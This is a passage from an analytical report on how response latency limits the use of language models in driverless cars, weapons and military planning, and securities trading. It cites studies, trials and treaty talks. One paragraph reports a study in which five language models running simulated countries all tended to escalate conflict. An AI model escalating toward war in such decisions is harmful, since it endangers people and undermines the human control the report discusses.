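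The smaller student model is probably less capable than its teacher. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke reported that performance rises with the amount of computing a model does while it runs. A model that meets its deadline might therefore still drive better with more time or a faster chip.

Waymo has the strongest road results of the systems described here. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than human drivers over the same distance, depending on the severity of the crash. These figures cover the whole system, including its lidar, checking software and remote staff, so they do not show how much the language model contributes.

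Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all train their driving models end to end, training the whole chain from sensors to path together. End-to-end training does not establish that a language model drives any of these cars.

The language models described here have quite different jobs:

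| System | Job of the language model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | plans the path | simulation and a city road test |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | plans the path | company timing on a car computer |
| Waymo's cars | advises the planner | 170 million miles for the whole system |
| Orion-Lite | trains the student | simulation |
| RT-VLA | trains the student, which can explain its driving afterwards | simulation |

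NVIDIA also intends to distill its large models into ones small enough for production cars, which its *LLM Info* lists as one of Alpamayo's core goals. The largest of these models, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, its language part would need about 1.9 seconds to write a 16-token explanation on Jetson Thor.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars already consult people, who respond much more slowly than the cars' own software. When a car cannot work out how to proceed, it sends images to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. Waymo's assistants give advice but do not steer or brake, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special team in the United States can move a car, and only when the car has already stopped.

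In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on answers from seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares the time that information takes to travel one way between car and assistant:

| Company | Average delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
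| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The distinction matters because only a remote driver is part of the fast control loop. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

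The network delay is a small part of the wait for advice, because the assistant also has to look at the scene and decide, which probably takes several seconds. The wait is acceptable only if the car can make itself safe first. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars move to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The car has to do this with its own sensors and computer, because a lost connection may be the reason it needs to stop.

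The car also has to detect early enough that it cannot interpret a situation. If it detects a problem 100 metres away, it can slow down and request help, whereas at 10 metres it has to respond without help. Stopping is not always safe either, for instance on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

Even advice that arrives in time can be wrong. The senator's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All seven companies had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. Nobody has established whether delay played a part in the incident.

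All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, which would show how many situations are beyond the on-board software. Staffing gives a rough upper limit on that rate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute and all the cars were on the road, the assistants could handle at most one request per car every 43 minutes. The real rate is probably much lower, because assistants who were always busy could not answer quickly.

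A large language model in a data centre could respond about as fast as these assistants. GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after about three seconds at its lowest effort setting, so latency would not rule it out for this role. Its advice would still have to be better than the assistant's in the school bus case.

### Guaranteed timing and other obstacles

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, requires engineers to work out how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, and to show that the car reaches a safe state within that time. Engineers can establish the longest possible running time for a brake controller that repeats the same short calculation, but this is much harder to do for a model that writes text.

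Jeon and colleagues show that a model's longest possible response time can far exceed its usual one. On a desktop computer, Alpamayo 1 wrote about 10 tokens per second. Its explanations had 11 to 20 tokens, so the longest took about two seconds, but the software allows up to 256 tokens, which would take about 25 seconds. An engineer who had to guarantee the response time would need to plan for 25 seconds or lower the limit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a lower limit may weaken the model's reasoning. They kept the original limit because they never saw an explanation longer than 20 tokens. This is reasonable in research, but it doesn't guarantee that a car making millions of plans will never produce a longer explanation.

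Manufacturers can avoid the problem by not relying on the model for safety. Jeon and colleagues note that developers often run a slow reasoning model alongside a lightweight driving model, and that high latency is acceptable in this design. NVIDIA likewise combines its reasoning model with independent safeguards. Engineers then have to guarantee the timing of the simpler software, which can reject a dangerous path or stop the car. But that software cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals, so the car may be safe but stuck until the slower model or a remote assistant responds.

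Rare events are harder to deal with than average latency because proving that a car handles them takes a lot of driving. In the United States, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. The 170 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025 are enough to compare injury rates but not death rates. A new model also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, so a manufacturer cannot simply install each faster or more capable version immediately.

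Power and cost limit how much a manufacturer can reduce latency with faster hardware. The workstation card that ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 151 milliseconds can draw up to 600 watts, more than four times as much as Jetson Thor, which took 0.94 seconds. A driverless car also needs a backup computer in case the main one fails, and the manufacturer has to pay for both in every car. This expense may be a small part of the running costs of a taxi that works all day, but it is much harder to justify in a family car that is parked most of the time.

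## Evidence from weapons and military command

Military decision loops also have very different deadlines, and armed forces rely on different software depending on the time available. The times below are approximate.

| Level | Example | Time available | What makes the decision now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence and terminal guidance (steering in the last part of flight) | a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile | fractions of a second to seconds | conventional programs and small trained networks |
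| Choosing and approving targets | deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target | seconds to minutes | people, with help from software |
| Planning | matching aircraft and weapons to a list of tasks | minutes to days | staff officers, with growing help from AI |

### Fast weapons that run without language models

Engineers automated the fastest of these loops decades before language models existed. US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a further order. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. It would fly 11 kilometres in the 36.7 seconds that GPT-6 Astra takes to start answering at high effort.

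Learned controllers have since flown mock air combat, which is much less predictable than a missile's final approach. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. Controllers trained with machine learning first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 610 metres in 1.1 seconds, half the time Claude Fable 5.1 takes to start an answer at its fastest setting.

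Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could have taken over but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights are evidence that a learned controller can fly fast and safely enough, but not that it fights better than a pilot, since DARPA did not say which side won. In a simulated contest in 2020, a learned controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but it knew its opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot supply.

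Some drones in the war in Ukraine use a much simpler program. The operator picks a target on the video, and image-tracking software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%.

Latency therefore keeps language models out of these control loops, but a country can build a weapon that operates without human control and without waiting for a faster language model. Such a weapon lacks a language model's ability to interpret a scene. An image tracker will keep following a truck even when the people inside are climbing out with a white flag. A language model might recognise the surrender, but it would have to do so reliably and within the remaining second or two.

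### Where armed forces use language models

In 2026, armed forces were using language models mainly for work with deadlines of minutes or longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that US defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In December 2025, the Pentagon had opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to its staff for work such as research and drafting documents, starting with Google's Gemini.

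*The Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Maven, a US targeting system that includes the language model Claude, had suggested and ranked targets for strikes on Iran. This work falls in the middle level of the table, where a model has seconds or minutes to answer.

Amodei made his statement during a dispute with the department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons because, he said, today's strongest models are not reliable enough. He did not mention speed. If he is right, a faster chip would not make these models suitable for such weapons.

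At least one public demonstration has used language models on board drones and a ground vehicle. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that the start-up Scout AI had used a large model to turn a plain-language order into a plan. Smaller models on the vehicles turned their parts of the plan into commands for conventional control software, and a drone destroyed a truck. Robot companies use the same pairing of a slow planner and a fast controller, which meant the language models did not have to keep up with the drone's movements. One demonstration by the company that sells the system is weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who hides, moves or jams its signals.

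### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has timed AI tools against its own staff on planning tasks in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Several companies supplied the tools, and it is unclear how many of the tools used language models, so the results are only indirect evidence of how quickly language models can plan.

The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in August 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Developers had two weeks to build their tools, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Officers and tools each had to propose courses of action, or outline plans, for striking a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. DASH-3 followed in September with a scenario involving several branches of the armed forces,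 in which the tools had to account for risk, fuel, time and routes.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, people | about 16 minutes for 3 options | about 19 minutes |
| Time, AI | about 8 seconds for 10 options | under a minute |
| Usable options, people | – | 48% |
| Usable options, AI | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH-2 times come from a speech by Major General Robert Claude, summarised in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He warned that not all of the AI's options would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense points out that officers need more expertise to correct subtle errors than absurd ones.

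The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release from a few days earlier. According to the Department of War, the software in DASH-2 was about as accurate as people, and changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, since the officers' plans may have contained as many errors.

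The DASH-3 figures, which Nellis Air Force Base published, suggest that people make many errors in this work. But the comparison favours the AI, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, so officers who had practised it might have done better. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The base describes the tools as up to 90% faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%.

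None of these doubts affects the conclusion about latency. If the tools in DASH-2 had taken one second instead of eight, they would have saved seven seconds on a job that takes the staff a quarter of an hour. The staff lack time to check the results. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to check one tool's output.

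In practice, a program would have to rank the plans and show the officer only a few. The officer would then depend on the ranking as well as the plans, and would miss any good plan ranked too low to be shown.

### When a person has to approve

If a person must approve each strike, the model and the person take their turns one after the other:

time to approval = model's time + person's time

Human review times vary widely. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine every target independently. The table uses 20 seconds as an example of a very short review and five minutes as an example of a longer one. The model times of 37 and 200 seconds are roughly how long GPT-6 Astra takes to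 start answering at high and maximum effort.

| Model's time | Total with a 20-second review | Model's share | Total with a 5-minute review | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 22 s | 9% | 5 min 2 s | 1% |
| 37 s | 57 s | 65% | 5 min 37 s | 11% |
| 200 s | 3 min 40 s | 91% | 8 min 20 s | 40% |

A model that answers in two seconds is ten times faster than even the hasty reviewer, so its latency does not limit the loop, and a faster chip could save at most two seconds. Latency still matters at this level for the most thorough reasoning settings, because a model that reasons for minutes can be the slowest part of the loop.

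All 22 seconds between the picture that the model analysed and the person's approval count towards the action age. In that time, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 330 metres, and people may have entered a street that was empty in the picture. A fast model could check the scene again after the person approves and warn them if it has changed, leaving the decision with them.

Faster models also give a commander more reason to skip human review. Dropping the 20-second review shortens the loop by only 9% with the 200-second model, but by 91% with the two-second model, where the reviewer causes nearly all of the delay.

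### Speed pressure and the "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that if one side's weapons react faster than people can, an opponent that waits for human approval may lose, so both sides hand more decisions to machines. Neither can test its programs against the other's, because both keep them secret. A mistaken shot could then set off a series of automatic responses that escalates into a "flash war" neither side intended. Scharre takes the comparison from flash crashes in financial markets, where an exchange can halt trading when prices move abnormally. No outside authority can halt two armies in the same way.

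Required human approval can also become a formality when operators have neither the time nor the habit of disagreeing with the software. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot's operators had been trained to trust the software.

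Some experimental evidence supports the worry about escalation. Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a war game with autonomous weapons for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), and the speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, and its players knew it was about autonomy.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five language models run simulated countries, and all five tended to escalate. The simulation moved in turns, so each model had as long as it needed to answer. Time pressure therefore cannot explain the escalation, and a rule that slowed the models down would not have prevented it.

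One reply to Scharre is that military forces move more slowly than prices. A jet flying at 900 kilometres per hour needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, which gives governments time to call each other. This is convincing for forces that start far apart, but much less so for ships shadowing each other from a few kilometres away or for missiles already in the air.

Armed forces can also restrict automatic fire to defence. Crews have used guns like Phalanx for decades without starting a war, because these guns have a short range and fire only at objects that are already approaching. The Patriot case shows that this restriction does not prevent every fatal accident, but an accidental shot at short range is easier to contain than an automatic strike on another country's territory.

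Defenders of military AI can add that slow human decisions are not safe. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. Faster analysis might have helped them. If a commander has 30 minutes to decide and the staff take 19 to produce options, 11 are left for thinking. A tool that produces the options in one minute would leave 29.

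Commanders could use the time they save to check options, or they could act sooner and take on more targets. General Claude expects that a person will have to check the options and make the decision "for the foreseeable future". But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, praised the output of DASH-2 because it would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Each extra chain takes up some of the attention the faster tool frees, so commanders may end up with no more time for each decision.

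Scharre's argument does not depend on language models, because two simple programs that each return fire automatically could start the same exchange and would do so faster than language models. Language models become relevant if they let armed forces automate the judgments at the middle level, which have so far needed a person because no simple program could make them.

### What governments decided in Geneva

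Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva asked the convention's group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

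The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block a stronger mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

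The experts will start from a report they adopted on 4 September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description does not depend on speed or the type of AI, so it applies equally to a program from the 1980s and a language model that can do the same things.

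EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that earlier drafts required a weapon system's parts to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to operate together. Software that analyses sensor data for a weapon could then be part of the weapon system, because it can contribute to an attack, and states might have to review its legality. On that reading, a language model that ranks targets could fall under the rules even if it is far too slow to guide anything in flight.

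No provision sets a time in seconds or minutes. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) suggested limiting how long a system may operate and how many attacks it may make by itself. It also called for systems that people can deactivate "in a timely manner" or that can disable themselves. A deactivation time that is timely for a drone circling for an hour would be far too slow for a gun that fires within seconds of detecting a missile.

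The draft did not define human control either. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to help ensure it, such as a responsible chain of command and limits on the types of target. It did not specify how much time a person should have to review a target, so it cannot be used to judge whether 20 seconds is enough.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes a clearer distinction between judgement and control that Pakistan proposed in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that judgement, for instance by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

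A close-in gun in automatic mode operates too fast for anyone to judge each shot, but the crew can still control it by setting beforehand where, when and against what it may fire. With a slower weapon, the operator can also call off an attack in progress, provided they learn of the problem early enough and the radio link works.

In September, delegates argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Supporters of the first version feared the second would allow control by a machine. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the United States and others had "human control" removed.

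The final report also omitted several safeguards that were in the June draft. These included the limit on the number of autonomous attacks, a rule that a system may not substantially change its targets or mission without human approval, and a ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available beforehand, and does not require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection.

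The rule on changing targets would have mattered most for fast models. If a system can choose a new target in two seconds but must wait 20 seconds for a person to approve it, the wait is the safeguard. Without the rule, that safeguard depends on each country's policy.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants more than the deleted provisions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

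Its example for the second proposal is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus is a lawful target when someone classifies it, but no longer is when the weapon arrives. A tank doesn't change use in this way, so a decision to attack it goes out of date much more slowly. An earlier draft included this restriction, and the experts could restore it when they start work in 2027.

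## Evidence from trading

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of every standing offer to buy or sell a share. It fills the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest first. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so when two traders react to the same event, one trader's message is always handled before the other's.

Suppose a fund is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price of a closely related contract jumps, which makes the shares worth £10.02. The fund tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to buy. If a buyer's message reaches the exchange first, that buyer gains £20 at the fund's expense. A buyer whose message arrives a millionth of a second after the cancellation or another buyer's order gains nothing, however well they understood the price jump.

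Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how common these races are. Ordinary market data omit the failed orders of traders who lose a race, so the researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute, and the races made up 22% of trading in those shares. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimated the total for the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

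Other kinds of trading leave more time. The ranges below are approximate.

| Activity | Time available | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for outdated offers | microseconds | speed |
| Market making (offering to buy and to sell at once) | microseconds to milliseconds | speed and accurate prices |
| Trading on news | milliseconds to minutes | speed, and understanding if the news is hard to interpret |
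| Managing a portfolio | hours to days | forecasting |

The range for news is wide because some news needs no interpretation. When the US government publishes an inflation figure, a program only has to compare one number with another. Digital AI Finance's *Automated Trading System* examined such announcements from 2019 to 2025 and found that the vast majority of trading profits came within 200 microseconds on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and within 30 milliseconds on Eurex, a European exchange. A court ruling or a merger contract takes longer to interpret, so a language model has a better chance there.

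### A gap of 14,000 times

Trading firms use chips programmed for a single task. STAC, a company that audits trading technology, timed one that took as little as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from the last bit of market data it needed to the first bit of its order (STAC, 2024). That time covers little more than receiving data and sending an order. Small neural networks that forecast prices take longer. In a 2026 STAC audit, three networks of different sizes gave 99% of their answers in under 2, 3 and 8 microseconds, respectively.

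On a real exchange, the signals also have to pass through cables and network equipment. Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance* gives 2.8 microseconds as the shortest time between market data leaving Eurex's network and an order coming back. According to Eurex's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics*, the fastest traders may start sending a reply when the first bit of a data packet arrives. They read the rest of the packet while the reply is going out, and redirect the reply to a discard address if the packet is uninteresting. A language model, by contrast, has to read its whole input before it can choose an answer.

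OpenAI's Decisions API, which was faster than Jev in *System1-Arena*, took 140 milliseconds per answer. Compared with a race that a trader wins by 10 microseconds, that is

140,000 microseconds ÷ 10 microseconds = 14,000 times as long

If the winner of a race finished one second ahead of the runner-up, the model would arrive almost four hours later.

A firm could remove the network delay by running a model next to the exchange. But the fastest open model in *System1-Arena* still took 21 milliseconds on a local GPU, which is 2,100 times the 10 microseconds available. NVIDIA's Groq hardware takes about 290 microseconds to write a single token with Gemma 4 31B, which is 29 times too long, not counting the time to read the input.

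For the model to answer in microseconds, distillation would have to shrink it enormously, because all the weights must fit on the processor, next to the circuits that use them. NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* describes a forecasting network with 16.7 million weights that produced 99% of its answers within 14.2 microseconds. That network filled almost an entire GPU, and the timing excludes calculations the program finishes before new data arrive. The smallest Qwen3 model in *System1-Arena* has 36 times as many weights and was already far less accurate than the larger ones.

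Even if engineers got a useful language model to respond within 10 microseconds, a simpler model would run faster on the same chip and win the race. A rule such as "buy if the related contract has risen and this offer hasn't moved" requires no understanding of language. Better judgement could help a little, since Aquilina and colleagues found that about a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later. But a slower trader with better judgement could only avoid the bad races, because a faster rival would take the good ones.

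Slow traders also lose money when they are not trying to race, because faster traders take their standing offers once the prices are out of date. Firms outside the six fastest supplied 58% of the offers that racing traders took. The cost is about half a basis point (0.005%) of the value traded, or 50 pence on £10,000. An investor who holds shares for months would hardly notice this, but a language model that tried to make markets would pay it many times a day and would need to earn more than that from each trade to stay in business.

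### How language-model traders have performed

Researchers have built many language-model traders that make slower decisions. *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), found 80 studies that tested a system's own trades in a simulated, historical or live market. Only 47 stated transaction costs, so some of the published returns are probably too high.

The largest record of live trading comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their company, DXRG, ran two fleets of agents that followed users' instructions. One traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble) and the other traded perpetuals (futures contracts without an end date).

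| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 69 days, June to August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, about 100 active at a time |
| Money | users' own cryptocurrency | mostly simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices |
| Time between decisions | about 5 minutes | usually 15 minutes to 4 hours |
| Sample | about 300,000 actions | 14,596 completed orders |
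| Fee per purchase or sale | 2.3% | 0.055%, after adjustment |
| Result | 16.2% of accounts made a profit | total loss of $217,000 by late July |

In the first fleet, buying and then selling a coin cost about 4.6% in fees, so the price had to rise by nearly 5% before an agent broke even. The median account returned 49% of the money deposited in it. Users together withdrew 92% of their total deposits, which suggests that larger accounts did better.

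Fees explain much less of the second fleet's loss, since it would still have lost $148,000 without them. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, while human traders on the same exchange did so on 50% of 16,009. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, so faster trading does not explain the humans' higher success rate. The simulated accounts ignored slippage, the amount by which an order moves the price against the trader, so real results would probably have been worse.

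Other live tests have found profits. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents could make money in real time and often did better than buying and holding. But one of its agents lost 38.72% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A difference that large on a single stock may be due as much to luck as to the model.

Luck is hard to rule out in any live trading test. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), for example, compared 21 models in live markets over 50 days, and researchers can't rerun those days to check whether the same model would win again.

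*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of the US stock market, including most of 2026, instead of trading live, so that the test could be repeated. The models saw each headline only after its publication time. Six models completed 91 runs, making decisions once every five trading days and paying realistic costs. In the 2026 runs with company names hidden, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%.

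Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang also calculated what each agent would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as growth stocks. No run earned significantly more than that. The models were mostly small and mid-sized and had a general prompt, so a stronger model with private data might do better.

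### Whether they lacked speed or skill

Delay cannot explain the results in Wang's study. The agents decided after the market closed and their orders went through at the next opening, so a model could have taken hours to decide without delaying its trades.

The models also gained nothing measurable from the news they read. In a second set of runs, two of them traded without headlines or with another company's headlines, and they earned about as much as before. The five models that traded regularly all preferred shares with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's returns.

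Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations from live trading and gave them to three models, freezing prices while each model decided. In a version of the test where the models had to pick a trade, their choices ranked between the 49th and 51st percentile of those available, where chance would give the 50th. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, by contrast, pausing the game turned many of GPT-6 Astra's losses into wins. Faster models are unlikely to trade better, since *System1-Arena* found that fast models lag at forecasting.

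Speed is most likely to matter when trading on news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, a popular design in which several language-model agents discuss each trade. Even its fastest configuration typically took more than four minutes to decide. That delay is harmless for a decision made once a day, but prices can move a long way in the four minutes after a profit warning.

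It is unclear how much a faster reader of the news could earn. Wang looked at ten large US companies in 2026 and found that news about earnings or forecasts moved their shares by an average of 0.40% within about an hour. A trader who acted at the start of the next five-minute period and held until the following day's close would have earned 0.28% after costs. That figure comes from 38 events in a single earnings season, too few to distinguish it from zero. None of these results shows what a model that reads a headline in 140 milliseconds would earn against professional programs that react sooner.

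Tests on past data can hide this delay, much as paused games do. Wang tested a rule that bought a share after good company news and bet against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many tests do, the rule made an average profit of 0.32% per trade. However, many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices from before the news existed. When it had to wait for the next opening, it lost 0.067% per trade.

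The second DXRG fleet may have lost money by reacting too slowly when selling. About 43% of its positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those ended in a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatic orders to sell each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding the worst losses.

These automatic orders act as a fast controller under a slow planner. The improvement does not prove that the models were too slow, because they may also have chosen to hold losing positions. The improvement was also too small to make the fleet profitable. None of the 16 selling rules the researchers tried earned money on average, so the agents still needed better ideas about what to buy.

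### Language models that prepare trades for faster programs

A language model can do its work before it is time to trade. For example, it can score headlines from very bad to very good, and an ordinary program can then combine the scores with prices and place the orders.

Wang tested how well scores from GPT-5.6 Luna, and from a program that only looked for positive and negative words, ranked shares by their next-day returns. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was 0.005 for the word program and 0.021 for Luna, a small but statistically significant improvement. Trading on Luna's scores would have been expensive because 82% of the top-rated shares changed each day. A cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain. The companies were among the largest in the United States, and Wang cites earlier research in which a GPT model's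 scores predicted returns better for small companies, whose prices adjust to news more slowly.

A model could also prepare for a scheduled event, such as an earnings report, by reading the company's past reports and writing rules for each likely outcome. One rule might be to buy if sales exceed a certain figure and the company raises its forecast. A fast program would then only have to compare numbers.

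Language models can also write the trading code itself. *Quant-Arena* (2026) had nine language models write formulas that rank shares, then tested the resulting strategies on prices from 2024. Five of the nine models' strategies lost between 3% and 12%. A system called Kepler-1 finished ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's formula ranked the shares more accurately (a correlation of 0.101 against 0.085). Sizing and timing trades well therefore seems to be a separate skill from forecasting.

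Tests on old prices may also overstate the ability of a model that has memorized those prices. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. Models from 2026 may have memorized a good deal about 2024 as well.

At least one large firm has used this method. Man Group, a London investment company, told Bloomberg in July 2025 that its AlphaGPT system comes up with trading ideas, writes the code and tests it on past data. The company said its investment committee had approved some of the resulting signals for live trading. Approval means experienced traders found the ideas worth trying, which is weaker evidence than a record of profits.

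With either method, the language model's latency hardly affects the trades. If a model takes ten minutes to produce a formula that a firm uses for six months, cutting the ten minutes to one lets the firm test more formulas but does not make any order arrive sooner.

### Delays that markets impose

Some exchanges deliberately slow trading. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The exchange uses this time to update certain orders before a faster trader can exploit an outdated price. Such a "speed bump" offsets small differences in speed between professional traders, but a model with a latency of 140 milliseconds would need a delay 400 times as long to react.

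A batch auction would help a slow trader more. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then fills them all at one price, so arriving early within the interval brings no advantage. If news can break at any point in an interval of length T, a trader with a delay of L catches the same auction with probability

1 − L ÷ T

as long as L is shorter than T. With auctions every tenth of a second, a 140-millisecond model would always miss the first one. With auctions every second, it would catch 86% of them and compete on price with traders who are thousands of times faster. It would still need a good forecast to make money. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races, for instance through batch auctions, would lower investors' trading costs by 17%, but most stock exchanges still trade continuously for most of the day.

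Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. According to Wang and Saxena, the price of a large US share may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Even TradingAgents could usually finish a decision during the pause.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 led US regulators to introduce trading pauses for individual shares. During the crash, share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to the regulators' report, a large investor had started a program to sell stock-index futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

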